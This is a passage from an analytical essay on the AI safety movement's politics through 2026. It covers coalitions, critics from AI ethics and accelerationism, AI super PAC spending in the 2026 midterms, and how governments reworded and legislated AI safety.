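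Popular, modest demands sometimes failed too. Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights would have required a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a chatbot companion. It passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote, even after Kremer led a group from Humans First to his office, as Spitfire News reports. According to Democracy Now!, Trump cancelled a May signing ceremony for an order on AI regulation after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others reportedly warned him about it. Both episodes support McCoy's view of how much power the industry has, but they also show that the alliances he recommends could not yet match it.

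The best evidence that a broad alliance could someday succeed comes from Leicht's own essay. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition that reached them through Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks it worked because the senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that it would have carried less weight if safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right. The vote was a victory for a broad alliance, but the AI safety movement had not built that alliance. The alliance was also blocking a law, which is usually easier than passing one.

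His warning about fake grassroots support proved accurate within a year. The Center for AI Safety had started the project that became Humans First, with early money from Open Philanthropy, and some Trump allies accused the new group of being a front. One of them, the publisher Jordan Schachtel, compared it to an old product in a new wrapper. Kremer replied that the center had received nothing from Dustin Moskovitz for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived. She had to spend an interview answering questions about the money when she wanted to talk about AI models.

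Evidence that these alliances damage experts' credibility is harder to find. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the declaration alongside Glenn Beck, and there is no sign that officials took them less seriously afterwards. Safety organisations still act as though their credibility is at risk. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the remark.

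Turnout remains the weakest part of the case for a broad coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* doubted that striking screenwriters, people living next to data centres and researchers who write about the singularity had enough in common to agree on one goal. At the New Orleans meeting, such people agreed on 33 goals. But the leaders' agreement did not bring their members into the street. In San Francisco, the walkout had 22 partners and drew about as many people as Stop the AI Race had drawn in September on a few days' notice. Irreplaceable was only two months old and plans to spend 2026 recruiting, so the walkout may have come too early to be a fair test.

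Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which made progress by pairing young activists with laws against sexual abuse images of children. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, credits the group with two landmark state laws in six years. That is a better legislative record than either coalition has. But Encode also signed the Pro-Human declaration, so a group can keep a narrow identity and still join a broad coalition. Opponents of data centres did something similar at the July march, where they kept their own campaigns but marched for an afternoon under another group's demand.

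## Critics, rivals and organised opposition

In August 2025, soon after the Senate struck out the proposed ban on state AI laws, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future to campaign for light regulation. The order of events fits a 1996 theory by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg about when movements gain organised opponents.

### When a counter-movement forms

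Simin Fadaee explains Meyer and Staggenborg's theory of counter-movements in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014). Meyer and Staggenborg expected a counter-movement to form if the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help opponents organise. Opposition lasts longer if its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger division over values, as American opponents of abortion did by linking abortion to religion and the family.

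Scholars disagree about what counts as a counter-movement. Some reserve the term for resistance to social change. Meyer and Staggenborg use it for a movement whose claims are contrary to those of an earlier one. Fadaee limits it to movements that mobilise against another movement, and excludes sporadic protest.

Some opponents of AI safety pass these tests and others don't. Advocates of faster AI development make contrary claims, since they want fewer restraints on developers. Scholars of AI ethics often want more restraints, but disagree with AI safety advocates about which harms deserve them. They are better described as rivals, competing for the same grants and for the attention of the same journalists and officials. Their field also has its own origins, which *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces to a long tradition of research on the social effects of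 algorithms that gained momentum when working systems began to cause visible harm.

### The case from AI ethics

AI ethics scholars focus on people whom automated systems have already harmed. Research in their field found, for instance, that face-analysis software made more errors for some combinations of race and sex than for others, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. These scholars accuse the AI safety movement of treating such harms as less important than a disaster that has not happened.

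Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a historical version of this charge in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist community. They trace AI safety to a cluster of beliefs they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the less familiar ones looked forward to radically improved humans, superintelligent machines or the settlement of space.

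Gebru and Torres connect these beliefs to eugenics, the old programme to improve humanity by controlling who had children, because both depend on ranking people by intelligence. They also see a religious pattern in which the same technology could bring paradise or the apocalypse, and believers conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does.

Gebru and Torres's history of the TESCREAL bundle is partly right, as the origins of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute show. But a belief's origins don't settle whether it is true, and most recent safety papers seem to come from people outside the movement. The bundle also groups together opponents such as Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and accelerationists, who want no halt. Gebru and Torres could answer that both sides still agree that superintelligence will decide humanity's future.

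Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) raise an objection that doesn't depend on ancestry. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, they take long-term risks seriously but think the usual reasoning about superintelligence goes wrong in several places.

Critics object first to the determinism in AI safety arguments. A guess that superintelligence may arrive becomes an assumption that it will, and the debate moves from which AI systems people want to how to align the coming one. Critics also object to the arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives gives a product larger than any benefit to people now alive, so no present violation of human rights could weigh as much. The 1% is itself an opinion collected from experts, not a frequency observed over many trials.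 The method also favours dangers with short causal chains. Abuses of rights could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but that route is hard to model and so gets little attention.

Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it wouldn't threaten their profits unless AI escaped control, at which point profits would no longer matter. Liability for discrimination or water use, by contrast, would cost them money next year. They point to Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety and to a fellowship it funded, which placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

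Their charge of determinism fits people who plan for superintelligence better than people who campaign to prevent it. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, which would make no sense if the technology were inevitable. Critics can fairly challenge the arithmetic where advocates use it, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it. If there is a few per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within some decades, that matters to billions of people now alive. No one can assess an unprecedented danger without judgement, and AlgorithmWatch's own account of how rights abuses lead to collapse relies heavily on it.

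*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, defends the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Under this rule, uncertainty alone is no reason for silence. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and a certain injustice, which is AlgorithmWatch's question.

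*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the newest version of the critique, tries to measure the division. It takes its theory from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and prosperous man, as if he stood for humanity in general. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety does the same when it decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They cite Max Tegmark's remark that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

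Researchers used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and stated in advance which results would contradict their claims. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

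Part of this result comes from how Silva and Oduro defined the categories. Each paper could belong to only one class, and their definition of ethics included discrimination, while their definition of safety listed misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would almost always count as ethics, however its authors would have classified it. Silva and Oduro say the definitions are their main design decision, and they took the safety definition from institutional usage.

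This problem affects another finding less, because that finding concerns vocabulary. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Similarly, most company safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere include it. This is good evidence that two literatures exist, but it doesn't show whether Black communities would gain from calling discrimination a safety problem. That may depend on whether the label brings funding.

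### Does talk of extinction distract?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people during 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, another on its immediate harms and the third on its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

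The effects below are differences between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
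| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

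Extinction headlines made existential harm seem more plausible by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm were also positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines distracted readers from those harms. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, was right at the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

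Hoes summarised the result on social media as showing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, objects strongly to that phrase but accepts the finding, noting that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. It argues more generally that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too.

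The experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines. Critics are usually more concerned about grants, staff and legislators' time, which can run out even when public concern doesn't. The rise in safety's share of conference papers is consistent with their fear, but conferences were publishing far more papers on everything, so ethics research could lose its lead without losing any money or people. The charge has failed as a claim about public opinion, but it is still unclear whether AI safety has taken institutional resources from AI ethics, because nobody has shown what AI ethics would have received if AI safety had stayed small.

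### Two research fields

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in the two fields. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by the share of its keywords that came from each field. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Randomly reshuffling the labels did not produce a figure that high.

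The links between the fields also depend on a small number of people. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single group rose to 90.7%.

Their own data allow a milder reading. They classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because these authors' work matched keywords from both lists. Many researchers may therefore be interested in both subjects but choose co-authors from only one. Keywords are also a crude guide, since an abstract can mention both fairness and robustness without the paper belonging to both fields.

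Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the safety side, that engineers find many ethics recommendations hard to use because they can't tell from a call for justice or inclusion what to change in a model's training. The two fields still share some problems. For example, ethics researchers who want AI decisions to be transparent and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know why a model gave a particular answer.

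Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds. All four groups valued research with human subjects as evidence about AI's harms, but technical researchers valued it less and collaborated across disciplines less often. Most participants came through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, so the field is probably more divided than this sample.

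Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, cited by Bo and colleagues, classify relations between AI safety and AI ethics as ranging from open confrontation, through mutual neglect and peaceful coexistence, to attempts at bridging. The 2023 pause letter prompted both bridging and confrontation. Some people from each field signed it, while Gebru and her co-authors on the language-model paper publicly criticised it for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

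### The case against restraint

Accelerationists object to both AI safety and AI ethics. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Its list of enemy ideas includes existential risk, technology ethics, and trust and safety work. He had explained his reasons more fully in an essay that June.

His argument about innovation is both moral and economic. He says that growth comes from technology and that AI could speed up medicine, science and teaching, so every delay leaves people needlessly sick or poor. In the manifesto he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also rejects the premise of the extinction story. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no more reason to want to kill anyone than a toaster does.

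Andreessen argues that the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. He therefore thinks the greatest danger is that China, rather than the United States, wins the AI race. On this view, a pause that binds only American companies would make that outcome more likely.

His third argument is that rules written in the name of safety would require licences and lawyers that only the largest companies can afford, leaving the technology in the hands of a cartel protected by the government. He therefore wants start-ups and open-source developers to build freely. Some AI ethics scholars make the same charge of regulatory capture.

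Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a looser and stranger version of these ideas, and its name is a play on effective altruism. It began on Twitter in 2022, where its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders drew on thermodynamics to argue that life and civilisation grow by capturing and using more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that attempts to steer it from above are futile and harmful. Some early statements expressed indifference about whether future minds would be biological. The fact that a process follows a physical tendency doesn't make its result desirable. Most politicians who oppose AI regulation don't need this philosophy to make their case.

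The innovation argument is strong against restraints on ordinary products but weaker against the Statement on Superintelligence, which would not restrict medical AI. The argument about China is strong if the winner of the race can control what it builds. If nobody can, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the winner's nationality makes little difference. Accelerationists who use this argument therefore have to defend the claim that superintelligence is controllable, and comparing AI to a toaster does not do that. Laws that cover only the largest developers, such as New York's RAISE Act, address some of the worry about start-ups but not the worry that rules will tighten later.

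Both sides say they oppose concentrated power. The Pro-Human declaration has a heading on the subject, and Andreessen in effect makes it a main point too. Fadaee notes that opposing movements often come to use similar terms. For example, feminists and their opponents both say they respect women's rights. In AI, one side fears unaccountable companies, while the other fears companies that regulators protect from competition.

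### Money and the 2026 elections

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for the rise of a countermovement fit this opposition well. State laws were a sign of the AI safety movement's success, they threatened investors, and the Trump administration was a sympathetic ally. But their definition requires a countermovement to be a movement itself, and Leading the Future fits that poorly because it has donors and professional staff but almost no members. Online accelerationism has enthusiasts but hardly any organisation. Together they resemble an industry lobby accompanied by a popular set of beliefs.

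The lobby wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its biggest donors included Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The lobby's main opponent, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Both work through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

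The sums in news reports vary because they include different things. Cryptocurrency companies ran a larger operation of the same kind, and some totals combine the two industries.

| What the figure covers | Amount, $ million |
|---|---|
| All crypto and AI super PACs in the 2026 elections | 250 |
| Crypto super PACs alone | 170 |
| AI super PACs alone, on both sides, across 68 seats | 79 |
| Leading the Future and Public First, in the primaries | 50.7 |
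| Of that, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | 21.3 |
| Leading the Future, in the general election | about 10 |
| Leading the Future, cash left afterwards | just over 20 |

AI super PACs spent most of their money before November, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate, state assembly member Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that the industry committees aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

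Leading the Future, on the industry side, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million for him, but he finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not defeat Bores's position. The spending against Bores may still have made other legislators more cautious, but it is too early to tell. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

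Afterwards the industry avoided close contests. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reported in October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

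The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

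That verdict comes from an interested party and is too simple. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger about data centres. But most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost. If voters had been choosing between strict and light regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than the others. A swing against the Republican Party is a simpler explanation, and voters who oppose a local data centre may not want a law on superintelligence.

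Counting crypto and AI spending together makes the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money, and $64 million of it went to the Ohio Senate race. Win rates can also mislead. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so a high success rate there would be weak evidence of its influence.

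American gun policy gives some idea of how a contest between opposing movements develops. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but gun rights groups, which had steadier income, kept growing for longer and depended much less on such events.

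The advantage is less clear in AI. The industry can keep spending as long as regulation threatens its profits, but Leading the Future relies on a few rich donors who may tire of losing. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The safety side also relies on a few donors and, in elections, on Anthropic, an AI company whose interests may change.

### "Doomer" and the attack on Altman's home

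Opponents of a movement also try to discredit its account of the world, which sociologists call counter-framing. Benford and Snow treat it as a normal part of any movement's life that forces activists to defend or revise what they say. The most successful counter-frame against AI safety is the word "doomer", which once meant someone who expected society to collapse from oil shortages or climate change. Accelerationists applied it to people who warn about AI.

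Calling someone a "doomer" treats a claim about risk as a matter of temperament. If an engineer says that a bridge has a 5% chance of falling, the useful response is to inspect the bridge rather than call her a pessimist. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher also put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. The word hardly describes somebody who thinks a good outcome is 95% likely. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, because the title of their book leaves no room for a good outcome, and this helps opponents apply it to everyone else.

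People in AI safety are partly to blame for the label "doomer", since they made "p(doom)" a standard term for a person's estimate of the risk. Their allies use nicknames too. "Data Center Darline" let Andrews avoid discussing electricity prices, much as "doomer" lets an accelerationist avoid discussing alignment.

The word took on a more serious connotation after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Police alleged that the man they arrested for throwing the Molotov cocktail then went to OpenAI's offices and threatened to burn them down. Nobody was hurt. Investigators said he was carrying a text that opposed AI and named people in the industry. These are allegations, and his writings about extinction do not by themselves establish a motive.

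PauseAI and other groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack, and PauseAI said that the man had no role in the organisation. Apart from the moral reason to condemn it, the groups have a practical one that follows from their own diagnosis. If several companies and countries are racing, an attack on one executive would not stop the others, while a treaty depends on the trust of governments and the public.

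Supporters of faster development blamed the warnings. They argued that anyone who tells young people that a company is about to kill everyone should expect some of them to act on it. Altman wrote on his blog that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", but he was referring to a critical magazine profile of him that had little to do with forecasts of extinction. He also wrote that people had good reason to be anxious about AI.

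The argument is partly sound, because speakers have some responsibility for how they phrase a warning, and remarks like John Sherman's about burning down the labs gave opponents something to quote. But it is not a good reason to stop warning people, because a forecast is no less accurate if someone who hears it turns violent. Doctors who perform abortions have faced far more violence than AI executives, and few people conclude that opponents of abortion must stop believing it is wrong.

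The attack also failed to keep the warnings on the fringe. Within five months, Altman and Dario Amodei were both calling for governments to slow AI development, and accelerationists could no longer use "doomer" only for people outside the industry.

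## How governments adopted and reworded AI safety

On 24 May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement quoted by Dazed, they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two months earlier, Sunak's ministers had said it was premature to regulate the kind of model these companies build.

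### Britain changes course

British policymakers at first paid little attention to the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the light-touch policy of the following years. Ministers left existing regulators to police uses of AI in their own fields, and in 2022 asked them to put serious concerns ahead of hypothetical ones. A March 2023 white paper continued this policy. Sunak's government also promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to give Britain AI capabilities of its own and encourage their use.

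The pause letter came out at about the same time. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in Parliament to argue that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The letter's signatories included Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". At the May meeting the three company heads told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit, and at the end of the month all three signed the extinction statement. In June Sunak announced the summit and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which now turned to safety. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with a mandate to test advanced models and protect Britain and humanity from unpleasant surprises.

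*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes this change of approach to a sense of crisis. Cheung's policy analysis focuses on the role of ideas. In her account, the release of ChatGPT and similar models spread fear of "existential threats", policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity's interests, and Britain changed how it governed AI in response. She concludes that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power.

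The order of events fits her explanation, but a study of ideas in one country is limited as causal evidence. Ministers adopted the language of threat as they changed course, but the study cannot show what they would have done without it. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, so any government would have felt some pressure to respond. Sunak also had connections in Silicon Valley and wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit, and the Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI ethics five years earlier. The company heads brought Sunak the warning and the idea of a summit in the same meeting, so it is hard to separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the people who delivered it.

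The same warnings put AI on the agenda in the European Union, the United States and Britain, but each chose its remedy from the policies it already favoured. The European Parliament added general-purpose models to a law it was already negotiating. President Joe Biden issued an order requiring American developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests, which also covered discrimination, privacy and workers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the Royal Society that companies should not be "marking their own homework" but that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

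Critics objected to the idea of safety that Sunak had taken up. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber criticised the summit for ignoring people whom faulty systems had already denied benefits or asylum, in favour of a danger hundreds of years away. Most people who worry about extinction expect superintelligence much sooner than that, but the point about whose harms counted was fair. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, asked whom governments meant by "the public" when they promised to regulate AI on its behalf. Wang reports that Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in Britain at the time of the summit, asked whether deepfake images from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.

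### Four summits

Before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, advocates set out what they wanted from it in *Taking control (2023)*, a policy paper on extinction risk. The paper described three levels of success. An insufficient summit would endorse voluntary measures that did not address extinction risk. At an adequate summit, governments would acknowledge that continued development of the most advanced AI could cause extinction and agree in principle to limit further scaling, meaning the training of ever larger systems. At an excellent summit, they would agree on concrete measures.

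The result was between insufficient and adequate. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not mention extinction or commit them to any limits. They agreed to hold further summits and commission a regular scientific report, and some governments and developers agreed to test models together. Sunak also persuaded China and the United States to sign the same text, although some Conservatives had opposed inviting China.

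| Summit | Official title | Main theme | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The risk of serious or catastrophic harm | Britain, the United States and China all signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | China did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Action and opportunity | China signed; Britain and the United States refused |

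The fourth meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. Only the first of the four had "safety" in its title.

The Seoul summit produced the most useful text for the movement, despite the summit's blander title. Sixteen AI companies promised to write safety frameworks that state what level of risk a company will not accept and how it will keep its models below that level. The promises were voluntary and drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

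*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI industry leaders talk, treats the addition of "innovation" at Seoul as an early sign of the change that followed. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's refusal to sign as part of a turn towards the new American priorities.

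Elections explain this change better than any new evidence about AI. Models grew more capable between 2023 and 2025, and nobody had shown that the danger had passed. Donald Trump won the American election with support from investors who favoured faster development. In Britain, the Labour government wanted economic growth and feared losing American investment. It had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but introduced no bill in its first year. In opposition, Labour's Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak as "inaction man". As technology secretary, he recommended "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that could outspend the British state on innovation.

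### The institutes lose a word

Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described the institute's work on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also announced a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic about using AI for economic growth.

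Officials played down the change. Hogarth, who chaired the institute, told Fortune (2025) that its focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle said the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, but his department said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned.

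Both descriptions are partly right. The institute had tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking since its early days, and it continued to do so. But it had also studied AI's effects on society, so security had never been its only subject. The risks Kyle listed to explain the name all involve people misusing AI. He did not include AI escaping its makers' control. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, arguing that advanced models have weaknesses that make them security risks themselves.

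In the United States, the term "AI safety" had become a political liability. Kara Frederick, a conservative technology analyst who later worked for Trump, called it "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, nevertheless asked Congress to keep the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had founded. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the institute but renamed it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

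Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports. But the tasks he set for the renamed institute were familiar. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with a newer interest in foreign influence through rival countries' AI. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which described it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing (NIST, 2025).

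Governments dropped the word "safety" but kept most of the testing. Scholars of AI ethics lost more than the AI safety movement did, because the British institute stopped working on bias. The word "demonstrable" also mattered, because the movement's central warning was about something that had never happened.

Less than a year later, in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the same American centre, CAISI, test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated agreements from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's preference for innovation without guardrails. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation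 and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an executive order in June told federal agencies to improve their cyber defences and work more closely with AI companies on security. The administration disliked talk of AI safety, but fear of hackers led it to adopt testing before release, one of the movement's main practices.

### What became law

While ministers were dropping the word "safety", legislators wrote some of the movement's proposals into law. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. A year after the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Encode also co-sponsored. It has neither requirement. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious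 incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar history. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation, which negotiations with the governor cut to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

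| Proposal in the movement | What became of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written safety rules | Compulsory in California and, from 2027, New York, but each developer writes its own |
| Outside audits | Lost with SB 1047, absent from SB 53, required in Illinois from 2028 |
| An off-switch | Lost with SB 1047, proposed again in Congress in July 2026 |
| Liability for harm | Absent from SB 53; lawyers rely on older laws |
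| A regulator with power over models | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
| A pause or prohibition | No law |

The duty that survived most easily was publishing a safety framework, which the leading companies had already accepted at Seoul. The duties dropped in California would have let outsiders check a company's work or required the company to be able to shut down its product. Bargaining favoured rules that placed little burden on the companies. The Illinois audits show that this can change and that the weaker laws did not end the campaign for stronger ones.

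The European Union began its AI Act before the alarm of 2023, as a law to regulate uses of AI and protect fundamental rights. Ritchie and colleagues describe how negotiators added rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", at first defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which then covered only a handful. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). None of the other governments discussed here has created stronger authority over AI developers. The movement's warnings probably helped bring general-purpose models into the Act, but European officials had built most of the regulatory system for other reasons.

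### The break-ins of 2026

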